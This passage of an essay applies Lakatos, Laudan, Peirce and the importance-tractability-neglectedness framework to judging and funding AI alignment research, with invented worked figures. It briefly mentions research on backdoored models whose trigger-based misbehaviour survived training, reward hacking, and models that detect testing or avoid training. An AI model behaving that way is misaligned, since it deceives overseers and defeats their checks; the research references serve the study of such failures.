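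Lakatos's essay contains a partial answer. A defeated programme can return by producing a new version that predicts more and has some of its predictions confirmed, but if its defenders fail to do this "after sustained effort", they have lost. Defenders therefore know what they have to produce, but not how long they may take. Lakatos accepted that people often recognise a decisive experiment only decades afterwards. By his count, scientists accepted that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory eighty-five years before they treated the mismatch as a refutation. Alignment researchers who expect very capable systems within a decade or two cannot wait that long to find out whether a programme has failed.

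A funder can set the time limit that Lakatos left out, because ending a grant does not require proof that the idea is wrong. The funder might give a programme four years to make and confirm one surprising prediction, and move the money elsewhere if it fails. The answer to Feyerabend's question of why not wait longer is then that waiting would deny another programme its chance. Some good programmes would lose support under this rule, though other funders could still take them up. A later section discusses how to set such rules in advance.

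### Laudan on the size of a record and its growth

Laudan proposed something closer to an account book. Moser (1991), in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*, summarises the method from Laudan's book *Progress and Its Problems*. Scientists add up the empirical problems a theory has solved, giving more weight to important ones. They then subtract two kinds of difficulty, again according to importance. An anomaly is an empirical problem that the theory has not solved and a rival has. A conceptual problem is a fault in the theory itself, such as a contradiction, serious vagueness or a clash with another well-founded theory. The result is the theory's problem-solving effectiveness:

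effectiveness = problems solved − anomalies − conceptual problems

A research tradition is a family of theories. Its present standing depends on how effectively its latest theories solve problems, and its rate of progress is how fast that effectiveness has changed over some period. Laudan argues that scientists should accept the tradition that now solves problems most effectively, but that it is always rational to pursue one that is progressing faster than its rivals.

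The table compares two traditions using invented figures. A problem of ordinary importance counts as 1 point and a major one as 3.

| | Older, 2022 | Older, 2026 | Younger, 2022 | Younger, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 60 | 68 | 6 | 24 |
| Anomalies | 12 | 15 | 3 | 7 |
| Conceptual problems | 8 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Effectiveness | 40 | 44 | 1 | 13 |

Over four years, the older tradition gained 4 points (1 a year) and the younger gained 12 (3 a year). Laudan's rule favours accepting the older tradition, because it leads by 44 points to 13, and makes it rational to pursue the younger one, because it is gaining faster. If both rates continued, the younger would catch up after 15.5 years, when each would have 59.5 points.

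A laboratory could follow both recommendations at once by using the older tradition's methods to decide whether to release a model and putting much of its research money into the younger tradition. Nobody should rely on the younger tradition's methods yet, even though they are improving quickly, but that is no reason to refuse them research money.

In *The Philosophy of Progress*, a reply to critics of his book, Laudan (1981) applied the distinction to Copernicus. He argued that in the sixteenth century it was reasonable to work on the sun-centred theory but unreasonable to accept it as the best account of the cosmos. The theory later proved better, but this did not make its early believers right to accept it on the evidence they had. He said the same of people who accepted continental drift in the 1930s. Critics complained that he wanted to have it both ways, and he replied that the distinction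 was designed to allow this.

Laudan's rule for acceptance needs a further condition when a mistake could be dangerous, because the tradition with the highest score may still be too weak to rely on. An astronomer loses little by using the best available theory of the planets, but a laboratory whose best safeguard is poor can decline to release the model.

### Can anyone count problems?

Koertge (1981, *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*) asked how Laudan could count solved problems at all. A theory has infinitely many consequences, so it seems to solve infinitely many problems, and the totals for two theories cannot be compared. Laudan replied that a theory gets credit only for explaining what people have already observed, and there are finitely many such observations.

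This removes the infinity, but people can still divide the same work into different numbers of problems. In the table, the older tradition's solved problems rose by 8 points. Suppose its supporters count success on each new data set as a separate problem, and the rise becomes 20. After subtracting the 4 points of new difficulties, the tradition has gained 16 points in four years, or 4 a year. It now appears to progress faster than the younger one, though nobody has done more research. Alignment researchers could easily do this, since new benchmarks appear all the time and a programme's supporters choose which ones to report.

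Laudan conceded that his method still needed clear criteria for separating one problem from another and for weighing their importance. His book does give a problem more weight if a rival has solved it, if it has resisted other theories, if it concerns basic processes, or if solving it would also solve narrower problems. An anomaly counts more heavily against a theory the longer it has lasted and the further the theory's prediction is from the observation. These considerations can put problems in a rough order, but they don't establish whether a major problem is worth three minor ones or thirty. A funder can try several plausible sets of weights and see whether the ranking of programmes changes. If it does, the ranking reflects the choice of weights more than the evidence.

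Moser adds that Laudan has no way to rule out makeshift repairs, because any change that raises effectiveness counts as progress. Laudan could therefore credit the team in the debate experiment with solving a problem by limiting the length of critiques, whereas Lakatos would wait for a new prediction. Lakatos's stricter view seems better for a funder judging a programme's promise, since a programme can accumulate many repairs without anyone understanding why it fails. But an engineer who needs a working system tomorrow has good reason to value a repair.

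Moser also objects that the method is circular. People need standards for an adequate solution before they can count solutions, yet Laudan wants to derive what is rational from the count. Laudan had already told Koertge that scientists should judge theories by the best methodology available at the time, even though later scientists may improve it. Whether or not that answers the objection, people using Laudan's method to decide on a grant have to agree on what would count as a solution before they add up the points.

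### Success without truth

Koertge's other main complaint was that Laudan's definition of solving a problem doesn't require truth. On that definition, a theory solves a problem if it implies a description of the thing to be explained, given the starting conditions. The theory doesn't have to be true or even well supported. Koertge imagined an asylum in which one inmate wonders why he is Napoleon. Another explains that he is the greatest person who ever lived, and that Napoleon was too. The inmates accept the inference and like the conclusion, so by the standards of the asylum they have made progress.

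Laudan answered that nobody can recognise a true theory, or even tell whether one theory is closer to the truth than another, and that it is irrational to pursue a goal if you could never know you were getting closer to it. He pointed out that scientists still say Ptolemy explained why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, even though his theory was false. He also denied that a community may adopt any standards it likes, because at any given time there are better arguments for some methods than for others.

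His answer is more convincing for astronomy than for alignment. A false theory of planetary motion is still useful if it predicts where the planets will be, but a false theory of why a model behaves well may fail when the model becomes more capable or detects that it is being tested, and those are the conditions that matter most. Alignment researchers also write many of their own tests, so they could meet their field's standards without making anything safer. As a partial check, experimenters can plant an aim in a model and test whether a method finds it. A method that merely produces satisfying explanations will fail this test.

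### Does a fast start predict a fast future?

Even with an agreed count, the younger tradition's 3 points a year measure its past progress, not the future progress a funder is paying for. Von Eckardt (1990) attacked Laudan's rule for pursuit in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, with special attention to a dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing. Cognitive science studies the mind as a system that processes information, and it draws on psychology, linguistics and computer science. A rule based on rates of progress is hard to apply to such a field, because the field has a short record, borrows results from older disciplines, and may have rivals that address different questions. The rule is hard to apply to alignment programmes for the same reasons.

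Fast early progress may also come from solving the easiest problems first. Suppose the younger tradition in the table gains 3 points next year, and each later gain is 20% smaller than the one before. Its future gains then add up to 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 points, so its score will never pass 28, which is below the 44 points the older tradition already has. Its record up to 2026 would be the same if it were going to gain 3 points a year for decades.

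Laudan's defenders can reply that his rule makes a high rate of progress sufficient for rational pursuit, but not necessary, so it doesn't forbid work in a field with no record. But the rule doesn't recommend such work either, and the reply doesn't help if a high rate misleads people. The rate is better treated as evidence to be explained. It is informative if the programme grew quickly because of a general method that should also work on the remaining problems, but it is weak evidence about the programme itself if members chose small problems or more powerful computers became available to everyone.

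Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, calls Lakatos's and Laudan's accounts "backwards-looking". Like several other later philosophers, he judges an idea by what further work on it can be expected to yield.

### Whether alignment has a paradigm

All three accounts assume that scientists can broadly recognise when someone has solved a problem. Many alignment researchers doubt that their field has reached this stage and call the field "pre-paradigmatic", a term taken from Kuhn. In Kuhn's history, the study of electricity was pre-paradigmatic in the early eighteenth century, when rival schools each had to argue for their own foundations. Sometime between 1740 and 1780, researchers became able to take the foundations for granted and moved on to narrower and harder problems.

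Alignment researchers disagree about how to bring about a paradigm change. Some advise putting a lot of effort into explaining their assumptions and tools to one another, so that a shared approach can form. Others answer that this misreads Kuhn, and that paradigms win because they solve problems the whole field finds acute, including people who prefer other approaches. On this reading, researchers should learn which problems their rivals think are important, then use their own methods to solve some of them.

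Kuhn's text supports the second group's view of how a paradigm gains its status. But he also thought rival camps often disagree about what needs explaining. Phlogiston chemists could explain why metals have so much in common, and chemists gave up that explanation when they turned to oxygen. As Koertge notes, the oxygen theorists had little interest in the essence of metals, so they felt no loss. Similarly, someone who works on the mathematics of agents may see little value in another method for reducing harmful answers, while the developers of that method may see no need for a precise definition of agency.

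The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks the label "pre-paradigmatic" has obscured how much some researchers already share. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, a manuscript not yet peer reviewed, he argues that at least some strands of empirical alignment research are unified enough for philosophers to study as a science. Their researchers use common techniques, make general causal claims, and build on one another's findings. His examples include training on human feedback, a variation in which a model criticises its own answers according to written principles, and work by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to misbehave only when a prompt contained a certain trigger and found that standard training methods sometimes failed to remove the behaviour.

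Dung limits his claim to empirical research, setting aside mathematical and purely conceptual work such as agent foundations. He says it remains unclear whether even the empirical research has a single distinctive subject about which it can establish general claims. His examples show that many researchers share techniques, but not that researchers with different approaches agree on which problems are acute. A paradigm needs that agreement to win. Parts of alignment can therefore already work like ordinary science while the field as a whole has no paradigm.

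Dung also argues that claims about alignment contain value judgements, which affects any count of solved problems. Suppose people underestimate how much long, careful answers help them, because such answers take effort to read. Then training a model on users' ratings has done less to make it helpful than the ratings suggest. Two researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether helpfulness is a solved problem.

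### Which solved problems should count

A solved problem is better evidence for a programme if researchers outside the programme also wanted it solved. Kenton and colleagues used debate to reduce reward hacking, a problem that worries people with little interest in debate. The newer debate protocol is meant to prevent obfuscated arguments, a difficulty that debate itself created. That work may be essential to the programme, but an account like Laudan's should treat it as removing a problem counted against debate rather than as adding to the problems debate has solved.

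Counting only problems that rivals recognise can change a decision. Suppose that in 2022 rivals recognised 50 of the older tradition's 60 points of solved problems and 4 of the younger tradition's 6, and that by 2026 they recognised 56 of 68 and 10 of 24. After subtracting the same anomalies and conceptual problems as in the earlier calculation, the older tradition's score rises from 30 to 32, or half a point a year, and the younger's stays at −1. The younger tradition's rapid growth came almost entirely from problems that only its own members considered important.

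Those members may still be right, since someone has to be first to notice a danger. A funder who applied this test strictly would never support work on a kind of failure that most researchers don't yet believe in. The test should therefore count for more in deciding whether to accept a method than in deciding whether to pursue it. A laboratory that wants to rely on a method should ask for successes that sceptics recognise. A funder considering a small grant can ask for less, perhaps one result that would surprise researchers in other programmes if it came out as predicted.

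Even a careful count leaves out problems that nobody has solved, because in Laudan's account an unsolved problem counts against a programme only if a rival has solved it. If no programme can tell whether a model is deliberately avoiding strategies that its training would reinforce, this failure lowers none of their scores, and every score can rise while that danger stays the same. Anyone who uses these scores to choose between alignment programmes should keep a separate list of problems that none has solved and ask how each programme would address them.

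## Judging promise before there are results

A new research programme has almost no record to judge. Some philosophers look at its promise instead, and call an idea pursuit-worthy if it deserves further work, whatever the current evidence for it.

Nyrup traces the explicit distinction between acceptance and pursuit to the 1970s, though he finds it implicit in earlier debates among Popper, Kuhn and Lakatos. Pursuing a theory may mean testing it, measuring its constants or applying it to new cases, and the reasons to do so can differ from the reasons to rely on it. For example, being easy to test is a reason to test a theory but is not evidence that it is true. *Pursuit and inquisitive reasons* (2022) adds two similar reasons for pursuing a theory, that it comes with a useful analogy and that it suggests new experiments.

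### Bohr's atom in 1913

In 1913 Niels Bohr published three papers on the structure of the atom. Ernest Rutherford had proposed that electrons surround a small nucleus, but according to the physics of the time, orbiting electrons should have radiated away their energy and fallen into the nucleus. Bohr assumed that electrons can move only in certain stable orbits and give off light only when they jump from one orbit to another. These assumptions contradicted classical electrodynamics, and he had no deeper theory to explain them. But his model gave a formula for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen that had the same form as the one experimenters had already found.

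In his papers, Bohr argued that his theory was worth testing and developing. Nyrup, following the philosopher Peter Achinstein, points out that Bohr did not claim it was true or even probable. In November 1913, Bohr told a colleague that he had stopped speculating about atoms and would wait for experimental results. One match with a known formula is weak support for a theory that contradicts well-tested physics, but it is a good reason to find out what else the theory can predict. Working on Bohr's model was time well spent, even though it was not the final account of the atom and physicists replaced it in the 1920s.

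The standards for pursuing an idea are weaker than those for accepting it in some ways and stricter in others. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, agree that scientists deciding what to work on may rely on analogies and rules of thumb that would be poor grounds for belief. But a well-confirmed result may leave researchers nothing interesting to do next, in which case they should accept it and work on something else.

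### Peirce's economy of research

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought scientists should choose hypotheses partly on economic grounds. He wrote that there are an overwhelming number of hypotheses, and that checking each one takes time, energy and money. A scientist who examined "all the foolish theories he might imagine" would need a miracle to reach the true one. Nyrup quotes a similar modern complaint from the physicist Steven Weinberg, who received about fifty new papers a week and had to judge most of their ideas not worth pursuing.

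Nyrup reads Peirce as saying that an idea is worth working on if people can expect to learn a lot for the resources they spend. The table applies this test to two ideas, using invented figures and assuming that the work will show whether each idea is true.

| | Safe idea | Bold idea |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is true | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Value of learning that it is true | 10 | 60 |
| Value of learning that it is false | 2 | 5 |
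| Expected gain | 6.8 | 10.5 |
| Cost in researcher-years | 2 | 2 |
| Expected gain per researcher-year | 3.4 | 5.25 |

The bold idea is probably false, but it is still the better use of two years. That ranking could easily change. If the work had only a 50% chance of settling whether the idea is true, and otherwise yielded no information, its expected gain would fall to about 2.6 per researcher-year, below the safe idea's. The same would happen if the work took twice as many researcher-years.

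Not all philosophers state Peirce's test this way. The blog post *What Should We Do in Science?* quotes a 2022 list of proposed criteria by the philosopher Jamie Shaw, in which the Peircean criterion favours the idea most likely to be true for the least expenditure. That would favour the safe idea in the table. Nyrup's version seems better, because it takes account of how much there is to learn. It also makes sense of Popper's odd-sounding preference for improbable theories. The theory that planets move in circles is less probable than the theory that they move in ellipses, since a circle is only one kind of ellipse, but it rules out more and is therefore easier to refute. This makes it reasonable to test the circle theory first, though it is a poor reason to believe it.

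Sometimes a project's chance of success hardly matters to whether it is worth pursuing. Duerr and Fischer describe "no-lose theorems", arguments that scientists will learn something important from a project however it turns out. Physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. If each answer is worth 10 units, the expected gain is 10 units however likely each one is.

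Outside such cases, the calculation is no more reliable than its inputs, and nobody can measure the value of a discovery before making it. Peirce's test specifies what to estimate. The following accounts are attempts to find features of an idea that could make the estimates less arbitrary.

### What an idea gives researchers to work with

Ernan McMullin distinguished two kinds of fertility in a theory, as Lichtenstein (2021) explains in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*. A theory's "proven" fertility is its actual success in meeting anomalies and opening new areas, and McMullin thought only this kind was evidence of truth. Untested fertility is a theory's potential for further development. To assess it, he asked whether an idea was likely to lead to interesting extensions, handle outstanding problems, connect separate fields or open a new one.

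Thomas Nickles also uses McMullin's name, heuristic appraisal, for this kind of assessment, which means judging what resources an idea has for solving new problems. He notes that scientists knew some of their most fertile theories to be false or inconsistent from the start. Analogies are one resource an idea can have. In the twentieth century physicists modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, and Nyrup argues that in cases like this an analogy lets scientists transfer a modelling method they already understand. The resemblance is weak evidence about whether the model is right, but it gave physicists calculations to try.

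An inventive supporter can find an analogy for almost anything, so an evaluator can ask for specifics, such as which equation or technique the analogy supplies and which open problem someone could apply it to.

Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer propose more definite signs of promise. They look for the potential to explain, the potential for many inferential links with other knowledge, potential consistency, and a programmatic character, meaning a plan for developing the theory. Because they require only potential consistency, the contradiction between Bohr's atom and electrodynamics would count against pursuing Bohr's theory only if physicists had no prospect of resolving it. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer add that someone deciding whether to accept a theory has to consider what it fails to explain, while someone deciding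 whether to pursue it should pay more attention to its plan.

They apply similar reasoning to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The search is worthwhile only if it has a method to guide it, some likelihood of success, and benefits that outweigh its possible dangers. A plan alone is not enough, since people can write detailed plans for hopeless projects.

Duerr and Fischer object that Šešelja and Straßer's criteria look too much like a forecast of whether scientists will eventually accept a theory. Physicists know that the Ising model, a simplified picture of magnetism, grossly distorts real magnets, so nobody expects to accept it as an accurate description. It is still worth studying for what it teaches about methods and more realistic models.

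### Weighing the virtues of an idea against its costs

Duerr and Fischer's virtue-economic account combines Peirce's weighing of costs with Kuhn's list of standards. An idea's benefits are the theoretical virtues researchers can reasonably expect it to show after more work, such as accuracy, explanatory power, consistency, and the ability to connect separate phenomena. Its costs are mainly the mental effort of developing it and the benefits researchers would give up by neglecting other ideas. An idea is easier to develop if it is simple, fits with established knowledge, resembles something researchers already understand, or comes with hints about what to do next.

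Bohr's atom would have done well on most of these points in 1913. Its accuracy was promising, because it already matched the hydrogen formula, and it was simple enough for physicists to calculate with. But it fit poorly with established physics, which made it harder to develop, since nobody could say which parts of the old theory still applied.

The evaluator combines these points using judgement instead of a formula. To keep this from being arbitrary, Duerr and Fischer ask evaluators to compare the weight they give each virtue with the past theories they most admire and their general views about science, then adjust all three until they are consistent. For example, the modern synthesis in evolutionary biology is a complicated union of genetics, zoology and palaeontology, so someone who calls it their favourite achievement but says that simplicity matters most has to reconsider one or the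 other.

The approach can explain why slow progress need not count against an idea. Research on general relativity stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, then flourished. Physicists following a rule that required rapid progress would have abandoned the theory. An evaluator weighing benefits against drawbacks could have noticed that few people were working on it and that its prospects were still good.

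One concern is that the account counts simplicity and a clear research plan twice, because they make a theory both better and easier to develop. Duerr and Fischer accept this because the same feature can serve two purposes. An evaluator still has to check that both benefits are real, or an easy idea will get credit twice for being easy. The account also leaves out money and equipment, as Duerr and Fischer acknowledge, so a funder would have to add them. *Pursuitworthy Experiments* (Fischer 2026) later applies the account to experiments, where the relevant virtues include precision, a clear signal and a simple design.

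*Sins of inquiry* (2022) instead criticises research for breaking norms about asking and answering questions. Duerr and Fischer reply that such norms give an evaluator no way to compare two projects that each have some faults. This is a serious limitation for a funder who cannot support every applicant, though a list of faults could still help to reject the worst proposals.

### Disputes about truth that are really about what to do next

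Lichtenstein argues that scientists who seem to disagree about which theory is best now often disagree more directly about which theory deserves further work. Deciding which theory deserves work means judging how good it will become, whether it addresses important questions, and whether it uses a good method.

When Copernicus began work, he had no developed sun-centred system to choose over Ptolemy's. He must have judged that further repairs were unlikely to make Ptolemy's system both simple and accurate, and that a deeper change might do better. After he published, many astronomers agreed about his system's merits and faults. They liked that he had eliminated the equant, a device Ptolemy's followers used to account for uneven planetary motion, and they saw that a moving earth conflicted with accepted physics. Tycho Brahe and others tried to use Copernicus's techniques in earth-centred systems,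 while Galileo and others worked on a new physics. Lichtenstein concludes that the astronomers differed mostly in how they responded to faults they all recognised.

Geologists had a similar dispute in the 1960s. Vine and Matthews, and independently Morley, proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and takes on the direction of the earth's magnetic field as it cools. Because the field sometimes reverses, the sea floor on either side of a ridge should show stripes of alternating magnetism. Researchers at Columbia's Lamont Geological Laboratory objected that some rock samples from near a ridge were too old to fit this model. Harry Hess, who had proposed sea-floor spreading, suspected errors in the data, and a later test changed the age of one sample from about 30 million years to 3 million. Both sides could agree that the mismatch was a problem, but they disagreed about whether a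 model had to explain those data immediately or could leave them for later.

Barbara McClintock argued in the mid-twentieth century that genetic material in maize could move in response to changes inside the cell, and used this to explain unusual patterns of colour in the kernels. Most geneticists were studying other data and did not even have a rival explanation for hers. McClintock paid attention to the single odd kernel, while her colleagues looked for simple patterns across many. "Simplify" and "look at what breaks the pattern" are both good advice, but two researchers who follow them can end up working on different parts of the same field. Lichtenstein therefore agrees with Kuhn that shared standards are imprecise and often conflict, and adds that scientists use them to choose questions as well as to judge answers.

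Beliefs about truth also affect which ideas researchers pursue, as Lichtenstein concedes. The Lamont researchers chose their work partly because they thought the new hypothesis less plausible. If somebody refuses to work on an idea only because they think it false, the dispute is about whether it is true. Three selected cases can't show how often this happens. The argument is strongest for Copernicus's first decision, because he had no finished theory whose success he could judge.

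A funder can test for this kind of disagreement by asking each side to describe what the other has already shown. If they agree on those results, repeating the experiments will do little to settle the argument. The funder then has to decide which questions matter and which method is more likely to answer them.

### The case against any general rule

Shaw draws on Feyerabend to challenge the search for criteria that identify which ideas are worth pursuing. Any such criterion relies on present knowledge, including views of what makes a good method or explanation, and research can overturn that knowledge. On this argument, an idea should be judged by what people know after pursuing it, so they can tell only in retrospect whether it was worth pursuing. Galileo's work conflicted with much of what educated people of his time accepted, and a rule requiring agreement with existing knowledge might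 have stopped it.

*What Should We Do in Science?* takes a related argument from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. To predict a radically new concept, someone would have to describe it, and would then already have invented it. Nobody can therefore forecast the discoveries that change science most.

Nyrup discusses several replies to Feyerabend's earlier doubts, and these replies also bear on this argument. In one, Alan Musgrave imagines a traveller choosing between two roads around a mountain, one usually clear and the other often blocked. An avalanche could close either road within five minutes, but the traveller still has a good reason to choose the usually clear one. This reply assumes that past experience is evidence of which road is more likely to be clear, which a thorough sceptic would deny.

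Musgrave's second reply does not rely on probabilities. Lavoisier's theory implied that all acids contain oxygen, so finding one without oxygen would be an interesting discovery, as it later was with hydrochloric acid. Musgrave thought the rival phlogiston programme offered only makeshift explanations of other people's results. An evaluator can thus compare what researchers would learn from two programmes in their best and worst cases without knowing which case will occur. Nyrup points out that this comparison still assumes some ability to foresee the possible outcomes.

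*What Should We Do in Science?* replies that people can predict whether an experiment will answer a question without predicting the answer. Governments fund fusion experiments because the results should show whether fusion power can be commercially useful. The post also notes that the sceptical argument assumes future science will change radically, which is itself a prediction. It suggests judging criteria against several possible futures, an approach that *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures* develops. For example, a rule that favours agreement with current knowledge would work well if that knowledge proves stable and badly if it does not.

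Shaw still has a good argument against any rule meant to work everywhere, but these replies show that fallible judgements can be better than none. Shaw accepts that people can predict the course of science with some success in certain contexts, so the practical disagreement is about which contexts those are. Criteria are likely to be most reliable for research that extends known methods, and least reliable for an idea that would change what researchers count as a good result.

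Others conclude from uncertainty that scientists should be free to work on whatever they like. Lakatos at one point accepted this freedom but also advised journals and foundations to refuse to support degenerating programmes. Nyrup finds this combination hard to defend, because good reasons for a foundation to refuse money also seem to be reasons for a scientist to stop. He prefers to separate the question of which ideas are worth pursuing from the question of what each scientist should work on. Researchers in a field can consider five ideas worth pursuing even though each of them should work on only one or two.

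### Can a judge set prior commitments aside?

People who know a programme well enough to judge its promise have often spent years working on it. Duerr and Fischer want evaluators to be expert and impartial, and to judge by the aims of science instead of their own interests. They admit this is an ideal and say an evaluator's opinion should count for more the closer that person comes to it.

Šešelja and colleagues make promise easier to judge by separating the evaluator from the person or group who would do the work. In their general formula, it is rational for Y to pursue X if doing so serves a set of goals Z. An evaluator can ask whether a project serves Y's goals without sharing them, just as a historian can judge whether phlogiston theory was worth pursuing for an eighteenth-century chemist. This helps when evaluators have different goals, but they may still disagree about how well the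 project would serve Y's.

Consistent criteria also may not be independent of the evaluator's existing preferences. An evaluator who admires mathematical theories will give weight to mathematical elegance, then find that the theories they already admired are the most elegant. Another evaluator could favour experimental work just as consistently. Duerr and Fischer expect most evaluators to converge because they will choose similar examples of great science, such as relativity and Bohr's atom. That may be true in physics, but alignment researchers do not yet agree on which achievements in their field should serve as models.

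Evaluators can separate some of the facts from the commitments. Suppose they agree that programme P scores 8 for explanatory promise and 3 for fit with established knowledge, while Q scores 5 and 7. Q wins by 12 to 11 if both standards count equally, but P wins by 19 to 17 if explanatory promise counts double. P wins whenever explanatory promise has more than one and a third times the weight of fit. The evaluators can report that threshold to show the funder how the choice depends on the weighting. The scores may still reflect loyalty, so it would help to have members of each programme score the other's plans as well as their own.

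### Questions for an evaluator, and conflicting answers

Together these accounts suggest that an evaluator should ask:

- What would people learn if the idea is right, and what would they learn if it is wrong?
- How likely is the proposed work to settle the question, and what would it cost?
- What methods, analogies or partial results do researchers have to start with, and what is their plan for using them?
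- If the idea conflicts with established knowledge, is there some prospect of removing the conflict?
- Whose goals would the work serve, and is the decision about one researcher's time or about what the whole field should keep alive?
- Which parts of the assessment would a well-informed critic of the programme accept?

The answers can conflict. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents, might do well on Peirce's test if success would be valuable enough to make up for its low probability. It might do badly on the virtue-economic account, because it has few links with current experimental work and researchers have to invent many of their tools. Shaw's argument is a reason to hesitate before holding that against it, since a successful theory of agents could change what counts as a useful experiment.

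Conflict with established knowledge is especially hard to weigh. Duerr and Fischer count it against an idea, because researchers can borrow less from other work. In Lichtenstein's account of astronomy, such conflict also gave Galileo and others a clear problem to solve. An evaluator can count the conflict in an idea's favour if someone has a definite way to attack the problem, and against it otherwise.

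The accounts also leave open whether to rank ideas or to set a minimum standard. Šešelja and colleagues point out that a ranking may have several ideas tied for first place because no common scale can separate them, and that the best single idea may not belong to the best affordable set. For example, a budget of 10 could fund either one project that costs 10 and is worth 9, or two that cost 5 each and are worth 8 and 6. The two together are worth 14, although each is worth less than the first project.

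## How researchers and funders rank research areas

Funders usually compare whole areas of research before they look at single proposals. They often do this by estimating each area's importance (how much good solving the problem would do), tractability (how far extra effort would help) and neglectedness (how little others already spend on it). According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed this approach around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy.

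### The framework as three ratios

In late 2014 the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gave each factor an exact definition, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours adopted:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When we multiply the three, the middle terms cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar. The table compares two research areas using invented figures.

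| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Present spending a year | $50m | $5m |
| Good done by solving 1% of the problem | 3 units | 1 unit |
| Share solved by a 1% increase in resources | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Increase in resources from an extra $1m | 2% | 20% |
| Good done by an extra $1m | 0.6 units | 1.0 unit |

Area B is less important than area A and harder to make progress on, but the next $1m would still do more good there because B receives so little funding. This advantage shrinks as spending on B grows. If that spending rose to $10m and the other figures stayed the same, an extra $1m for B would do 0.5 units of good, and A would be the better choice.

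The three factors can differ between problems by many powers of ten, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean a tenfold difference. A problem that receives $10m a year scores 8 for neglectedness, and one that receives $1bn scores 4. An evaluator can then add the three scores instead of multiplying the factors.

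People can easily misuse the framework by changing the definition of the problem partway through an assessment. Suppose the world spends $200m a year on alignment, including $5m on debate. Someone who combines the importance of solving alignment with the neglectedness of debate will overstate the case for debate by a factor of 40. 80,000 Hours also warns that narrow problems, such as malaria, tend to score better than broad ones, such as global health, because whoever defines the narrow problem can leave out the less promising parts. A funder comparing "interpretability" with "detecting hidden aims in language models" should first make the two descriptions equally broad.

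Low spending on an area is a good sign only if other people are neglecting it for bad reasons. They may instead have looked at it and found nothing to do, or they may be funding it under another name, as AI companies do when they make their products follow instructions better. 80,000 Hours counts only money spent directly on the problem. It accounts for indirect spending by giving the problem a lower tractability score, since someone has probably already tried the obvious ideas.

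The ratios suit problems where each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. In some research, each extra dollar achieves more. For example, a laboratory that needs ten people and a large computing cluster may produce almost nothing with three people. According to the EA Forum page, Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replace neglectedness in such cases with "leverage", which describes how existing work changes the value of additional work, including by increasing it.

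### Returns when nobody knows how hard the problem is

Tractability is the hardest factor to estimate, especially for a problem that nobody has solved. Cotton-Barratt starts from a simplified problem that is completely solved when total spending reaches a fixed difficulty D, and not even partly solved before then. If we do not know D even to the nearest power of ten, we can reasonably approximate it as log-uniform between a lower limit L and an upper limit H, meaning that every doubling within those limits is equally likely to contain it.

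The probability density at D is then 1/(D × ln(H/L)). Adding this up from L to the total spending R gives the chance that R is enough:

chance of success = ln(R/L) ÷ ln(H/L)

If L is $10m and H is $100bn, H is 10,000 times L, so ln(H/L) is 9.21. Each of the four tenfold ranges between them then has a 25% chance of containing D. This meets Cotton-Barratt's rough test for deep uncertainty, that no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing D.

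| Total spent so far | Chance that this was enough | Chance that the next $10m solves it, as judged before any work | The same chance if all spending so far has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | 25% | 1.03% | 1.38% |
| $1bn | 50% | 0.11% | 0.22% |
| $10bn | 75% | 0.01% | 0.04% |

The last column applies to a funder who knows that the problem is still unsolved. Failure so far rules out every difficulty below R, leaving only the range from R to H, so the calculation uses ln(H/R) in place of ln(H/L). On these figures, another $10m is about six times as likely to solve a problem that has already received $100m as one that has received $1bn. The guess about the upper limit matters less. Raising H tenfold, to $1 trillion, lowers the chance for the $100m problem from 1.38% to 1.03%.

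Cotton-Barratt connects this model to the three ratios in an overview of his work on the subject. For a small grant, the chance of success per extra dollar is about 1/(R × ln(H/R)), where 1/R is neglectedness and 1/ln(H/R) is tractability. Multiplying by the value of a solution adds importance. The logarithm keeps tractability within a narrow range. If $100m has been spent (R) and the upper limit (H) is $1bn, tractability is 0.43. Making the upper limit a thousand times higher reduces tractability only to 0.11, about a quarter as much.

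*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* similarly argues that one problem can easily be 300 times larger than another, but that calling it 100 times more tractable is a strong claim. Anyone who makes that claim must think that the problem is unusually easy, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a workable plan for the other problem. A critic who dismisses agent foundations as hopeless is claiming that nobody has a workable plan for it, and can fairly be asked to defend that.

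The assumption that difficulty is log-uniform fails when people already know enough about the cost to rule it out. If a task includes a long routine part that will cost at least $1bn, spending less than that has no chance of finishing it. In early 2020, nobody had yet paid for a COVID vaccine, but raising the budget from $1m to $2m would obviously not have been enough to supply billions of people. The assumption also fails if a slow method is certain to work at a known cost, because much of the probability is then concentrated at that cost.

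The problem may also be impossible to solve, however much is spent. If we put the chance of that at 40%, and $100m has already been spent without success, the next $10m has about a 0.7% chance of succeeding instead of 1.4%. The correction grows as failures accumulate, because each one makes it more likely that the problem is impossible.

Alignment differs from the model in two more ways. First, Cotton-Barratt's correction for past failure applies only if people would have recognised success, and alignment researchers might not. Second, timing is unusually important. Cotton-Barratt points out that people will probably solve most solvable research problems eventually, so extra money mainly brings the solution forward. If a field spends $50m a year, an extra $10m brings the solution forward by about ten weeks. Getting a disease treatment ten weeks sooner has a fairly predictable value, but solving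 alignment ten weeks sooner could be worth an enormous amount if a dangerous system arrived during those weeks, and very little otherwise.

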